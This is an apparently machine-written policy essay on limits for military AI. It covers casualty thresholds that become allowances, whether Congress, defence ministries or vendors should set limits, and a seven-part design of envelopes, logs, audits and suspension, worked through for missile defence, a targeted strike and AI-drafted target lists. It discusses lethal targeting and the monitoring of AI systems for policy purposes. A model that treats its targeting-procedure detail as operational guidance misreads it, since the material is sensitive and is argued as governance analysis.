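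### How a threshold becomes an allowance

A casualty cut-off value is meant to send the hardest cases to a more senior officer, but Dorsey points out that it also lets a commander skip that step in every case below the number. Proportionality requires a fresh judgement each time, whereas a commander with a fixed number may "rubber-stamp" a calculation. If the value is 20, nobody asks why a particular target is worth 18 lives, and the number becomes an allowance, or even a quota, instead of a trigger for review.

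One Israeli source, whom Dorsey quotes from +972, said forces could bomb anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two without special permission, even if the strike would kill 20 civilians. In practice, the source said, "the principle of proportionality did not exist".

Dorsey expects AI to strengthen the effect. Software may estimate the civilian deaths before the commander has thought about the case, and people tend to stay close to the first number they see, even when later information suggests a very different one. Commanders who keep accepting such estimates may also get worse at making their own. These are reasonable predictions from psychology, but Dorsey doesn't measure how often they occur in targeting. As a simple precaution, commanders could write down their own estimate before the software displays one.

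The armed forces could look for the allowance effect in their own records. Suppose the cut-off is 20, and a log contains 60 strikes with estimates of 18 to 20 deaths but only five with estimates of 21 to 23 (invented figures). This clustering just under the limit would suggest that officers were shaping their estimates to avoid a review. But they might instead have chosen smaller bombs to get under the limit, which would be a good result. Investigators could tell the difference by comparing the estimates with actual deaths.

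Abolishing numerical limits, as the Pentagon did in 2018, still leaves officers to decide which strikes need a senior signature, and a vaguer rule is harder to audit. People outside the Israeli military could see how far it had loosened its rules largely because the limit was a number, which had risen to 20.

### Who should write the limits?

A defence ministry knows its weapons and operations better than anyone else and answers for unlawful strikes, but it can undo its own rules. The White House's June 2026 memorandum replaced an earlier president's memorandum on the same subject and all its accompanying guidance, and ordered a classified annex. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC says the new memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights. Gallego warned Hegseth that a hurried rewrite of the directive on autonomous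 weapons could endanger American troops and allies, and asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risk.

A vendor can write limits into a contract, but Rozenshtein predicted in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (2026) that the government would buy unconstrained AI from another vendor. Seven months later, most of the Pentagon's classified work had moved to Anthropic's competitors.

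Contracts are more useful when the buyer writes the limits. Anke Allenhöfer suggests in her Lieber Institute article that a ministry turn the law of armed conflict into criteria it can check, and exclude any bidder that fails them. Bidders would earn extra points for systems that are easier to explain and audit. These criteria would influence a product while engineers are still choosing its training data and changes are cheap. But the ministry could also drop the criteria from its next contract.

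Rozenshtein argues that Congress should set the rules. An AI company shouldn't decide how the military uses its product, just as Lockheed Martin shouldn't choose missions for the F-35s it sells, and a defence secretary shouldn't settle the rules by bargaining with a chief executive. Congress could specify which AI systems the military may buy, and what companies must build into them or leave out. Rozenshtein argues that only legislation survives a change of both supplier and president.

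Castro (2026), in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, agrees that the limits belong in law and military doctrine but sees a larger role for the vendor. Contractors in aerospace and cybersecurity routinely set operating limits for their products, and safeguards inside a model could be a backstop if other checks fail. The Pentagon would keep the final say over lawful uses.

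The White House's memorandum instead leaves the rules to the executive and requires a yearly review because AI changes quickly. Congress could revise its rules just as often, since it passes a defence bill every year, though speed is a fair objection to most legislation. A better objection is that laws tend to be vague. Additional Protocol I already forbids excessive civilian harm, and Israel, which hasn't joined it, says its forces comply with the law of armed conflict. A new law that only repeated the general principle would probably not have kept the number below 20.

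The draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June 2026 shows that Congress can set clear limits on military AI but hesitates to set others. Besides the rules on supervision and records, the draft bans the use of AI in any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association, and no official could waive that ban. But the draft leaves out a ban on using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed eight days earlier. It is also less specific about domestic surveillance than rival Democratic bills, and it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI.

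The Republican majority accepted the text, which largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that the text also includes much of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, whose provision is meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force. Congress was still working on the defence bill in late October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged it to include strong rules.

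Congress, the ministry and commanders can share the job of setting limits more easily than any one of them can do it alone. Congress is good at setting a few absolute bans and requiring reports, but it would be bad at choosing the radius of an air-defence zone. The ministry can cap the number of expected civilian deaths that anyone below it may approve, and commanders can then set lower caps for each operation.

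Raising a limit should also be harder than lowering it. A commander could lower a limit at once, but a ministry that raised one would have to give written reasons, tell the legislature within a week, and renew the decision every 14 days. Under this rule, Israel's leaders could still have raised their limit on 7 October, but they would have had to defend the number again on 21 October, when they had had time to think.

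### A combined design

Vendor sign-off, legal review and advance limits are weak in different places, so an armed force can use each where it works best. A design that does this has seven parts:

| Part | Who is responsible | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Outer limits | Weapons reviewers | Rule out targets and conditions for which the system is unlawful or untested |
| Known weaknesses | The vendor | State where the model is unreliable and what it will refuse |
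| Envelope | A commander, advised by a lawyer | Set narrower limits for one operation, with an expiry date |
| Exceptions | A named officer, with a deputy | Decide each case that falls outside the envelope |
| Log | The software | Record every use, including refusals |
| Audit | Someone outside the unit | Check a sample of uses against the limits |
| Suspension | The auditor or a senior commander | Withdraw the envelope, or part of it, after a breach |

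**The outer limits** bind everyone in the field. If reviewers have tested a drone only in deserts, neither a commander nor the named officer who handles exceptions can approve its use in a city until someone tests it there. That officer may decide only cases between the envelope and the outer limits.

**The vendor's statement** replaces the phone call. In it, the vendor might report that the model mistakes ambulances for vans in 4% of snowy images, that nobody has tested it on handwritten Arabic, and that it will not control weapons. The vendor gives up any say in individual operations. In return, an officer who uses the model in snow must accept in writing a risk that the vendor described. A nervous vendor may list hundreds of trivial risks, so the contract should require error rates, and government testers should check some of those rates.

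**The envelope** contains the usual limits on target, place, time and expected harm. After Gaza, it also needs a daily limit on total expected civilian deaths, so that many small strikes can't add up to a massacre. Once a unit reaches the daily limit, every further strike goes to the named officer. Units could come to treat this limit as an allowance too, which is one reason to audit strikes that stay within it.

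The named officer has to be a specific person on duty, because a request sent to a whole headquarters can go unanswered while everyone assumes someone else is handling it. If neither the officer nor the deputy replies in time, the system doesn't attack.

The log records the model version, the limits in force, the evidence on the screen, the estimate of civilian harm and the time of each decision. It should also record who set each limit, because soldiers in Afghanistan couldn't always tell.

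**The audit** can check a sample of uses. Suppose a force logs 1,000 uses in a week and 20 of them break the limits. Checking 50 at random gives about a 65% chance of finding at least one breach, and checking 150 gives about a 96% chance. At two hours each, 150 checks would take about eight people the whole week. Auditors should also examine every claim of self-defence far from friendly troops, because of Talon Anvil, and extra cases just below the cut-off value.

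Suspension sends cases back to individual approval, so the operation can continue. It should cover as little as possible. If a model update starts to misread trucks, the auditor can suspend that version for trucks only. The commander whose unit broke the limits shouldn't lift the suspension. Units will hide mistakes if they lose their envelope every time they report one, so an honest report of a near miss should lead to a quick check before any suspension.

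### How two published designs compare

Blycha and colleagues go further than this design in turning limits into software. Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) starts with a register that links each military system to an accountable officer. When the officer delegates authority to another system, such as one drone in a swarm, the delegated powers can be narrowed but never widened. Software allows an act, forbids it or refers it to a person, and records the decision with the version of the rules it applied. Allies can load their own restrictions, so a shared operation has to respect each country's limits.

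AULA can also refuse intelligence whose source or integrity it can't verify. This would help if an enemy had tampered with a file, but it wouldn't have helped with the school in Minab, because the file there was a genuine but outdated American record and would have passed the check. A limit on the age of evidence would have been more likely to block it.

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, are more worried about the vendor. They define decision sovereignty as a state's control over how it uses a model, including which version it runs, what the model may refuse and who approves the final action. A vendor can weaken that control without bad intentions, for example by updating a model or threatening to withdraw it. Wei and Shu would therefore put commercial models inside a system that the state owns. The state's software checks where the data came from, sends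 the task to a model, applies the state's own restrictions to the answer, sends any serious action to a person for approval, and logs everything. The state can replace a model without rebuilding the rest of the system.

This would have made Anthropic's departure from Maven much easier, but a replacement still needs its own tests. Wei and Shu also forbid a model's output from directly triggering force. That is a good rule for a language model that helps plan strikes, but in air defence it would rule out a gun that fires on its own.

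Neither paper provides evidence that its design works in combat. Blycha and colleagues offer only their fictional rescue flight and plans for simulations. Wei and Shu describe their argument as conceptual and keep the inner workings of their system secret, so nobody else can test them. The combined design is also untested as a whole, although its parts are familiar from air defence, auditing and product safety.

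### Defending a base against missiles

The commander makes the main decision before the attack, with a lawyer and the engineers who tested the system. Weapons reviewers have limited automatic fire to uncrewed targets. The vendor has warned that the classifier sometimes confuses light aircraft with large, slow drones, so the commander excludes slow targets above a certain size from automatic fire.

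When a missile approaches, the system checks the limits and fires within a second or two, without anyone calling the vendor or a lawyer. If the sensors disagree, the duty officer decides in whatever time is left, which may be ten seconds for a missile or a minute for a drone. The auditor later compares each shot with air traffic records.

The system could still shoot down a friendly aircraft, as Patriot batteries did twice in 2003, ten days apart. If the first shootdown had suspended automatic settings until someone understood the cause, the second pilot might have survived. But a battery without those settings is slower against real missiles, so the commander needs a fallback, such as firing automatically only at targets on a ballistic path. A large raid in bad weather could also send the duty officer more doubtful cases than one person can handle, and some missiles would get through.

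### Striking one person

Suppose a drone is following a man whom software has matched to a known bomb maker. He has stopped at a house and may leave in 12 minutes. The envelope can't include approval for this strike, because nobody could have known two weeks ago who would be in the house. But it can specify who decides, what evidence the file needs and how much civilian harm would rule out a strike.

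The named commander decides, with a lawyer watching the same video, and there is no strike if the commander can't be reached. They might spend two minutes on how the software identified the man, and four looking for evidence from other sources, such as an intercepted call. Before seeing the software's estimate of how many other people are in the house, the commander writes down their own. That leaves about six minutes to wait for the man to come out alone, choose a smaller weapon or let him go.

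Some bomb makers will escape during the delay, and a few of them will kill people later. The software may also have matched the wrong man, and the intercepted call may be about someone with the same name. A unit that dislikes the delay could call the strike self-defence. The log would show how far away the nearest friendly troops were, so an auditor would have a good chance of noticing the false claim, but only after the strike.

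The design also can't make a government value the neighbours' lives. If the ministry allows 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior fighter, the commander can follow every step and still approve the strike, though the legislature would at least know the number.

### Drafting a target list

A headquarters uses a language model to read thousands of intelligence reports and propose 300 targets. Planned strikes take three or four days to prepare, so there is plenty of time for review. The model only drafts the list. Analysts check each entry, a lawyer reviews it, and the commander decides on each target.

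The software first rejects any entry that doesn't cite a real report or lacks a recent image. This catches fabrications like the one that nearly led US forces to board a ship. Analysts then read the original reports. At 20 minutes an entry, 300 entries take 100 hours, so ten analysts could finish in a long day. Legal advice and final approval fit into the following days, with another check shortly before each strike.

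The vendor should disclose beforehand how often the model invents or misreads a source, and which requests it refuses. If the model refuses to rank people for killing, planners should find that out in testing, before a war starts. A new version of the model goes through the standard tests before anyone uses it for the list.

The model's most dangerous mistakes may be omissions. An analyst can check whether a report supports an entry, but may never see a report the model left out, such as a note that the barracks has become a school. To find these omissions, a second analyst should research a sample of the targets from the raw files without seeing the model's draft. This won't help if the note is in a database that neither the model nor the analyst can search.

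Three officers can also look like three independent checks when they have all read the same summary, so at least one of them needs to start from the evidence instead.

### Is this too heavy for war?

The White House complains in its June memorandum that "undue bureaucracy" slowed the adoption of AI while America's rivals deployed theirs with little regard for human oversight. An officer under fire might make the same complaint about a seven-part design. If the enemy can change its drones in a week and approval takes a month, soldiers will die waiting for better equipment.

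Most of the checking happens when nobody is under fire. The missile defence gun fires as fast as it would without an auditor. The checks on the target list take hours, in a process that already takes days. Only the strike on a person becomes noticeably slower, by minutes, because someone has to make the judgement that the law requires.

The design needs staff to write and renew the envelopes, test model updates and read the audit files, but the Pentagon has been cutting the offices that do similar work. Standard templates would help, because staff setting up an envelope for a new base could change the map and the numbers instead of writing the whole document. In an emergency, a commander and one lawyer could write a 24-hour envelope and send it for review afterwards, as long as it stays within the outer limits.

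A very large war could overwhelm even this. If there aren't enough people, commanders should shrink the audit sample first, because they can still learn something from a small random sample. They should keep the log and the expiry dates, which take almost no time in combat. They should also propose fewer targets before they shorten the checks on people, since the software can always produce more names.
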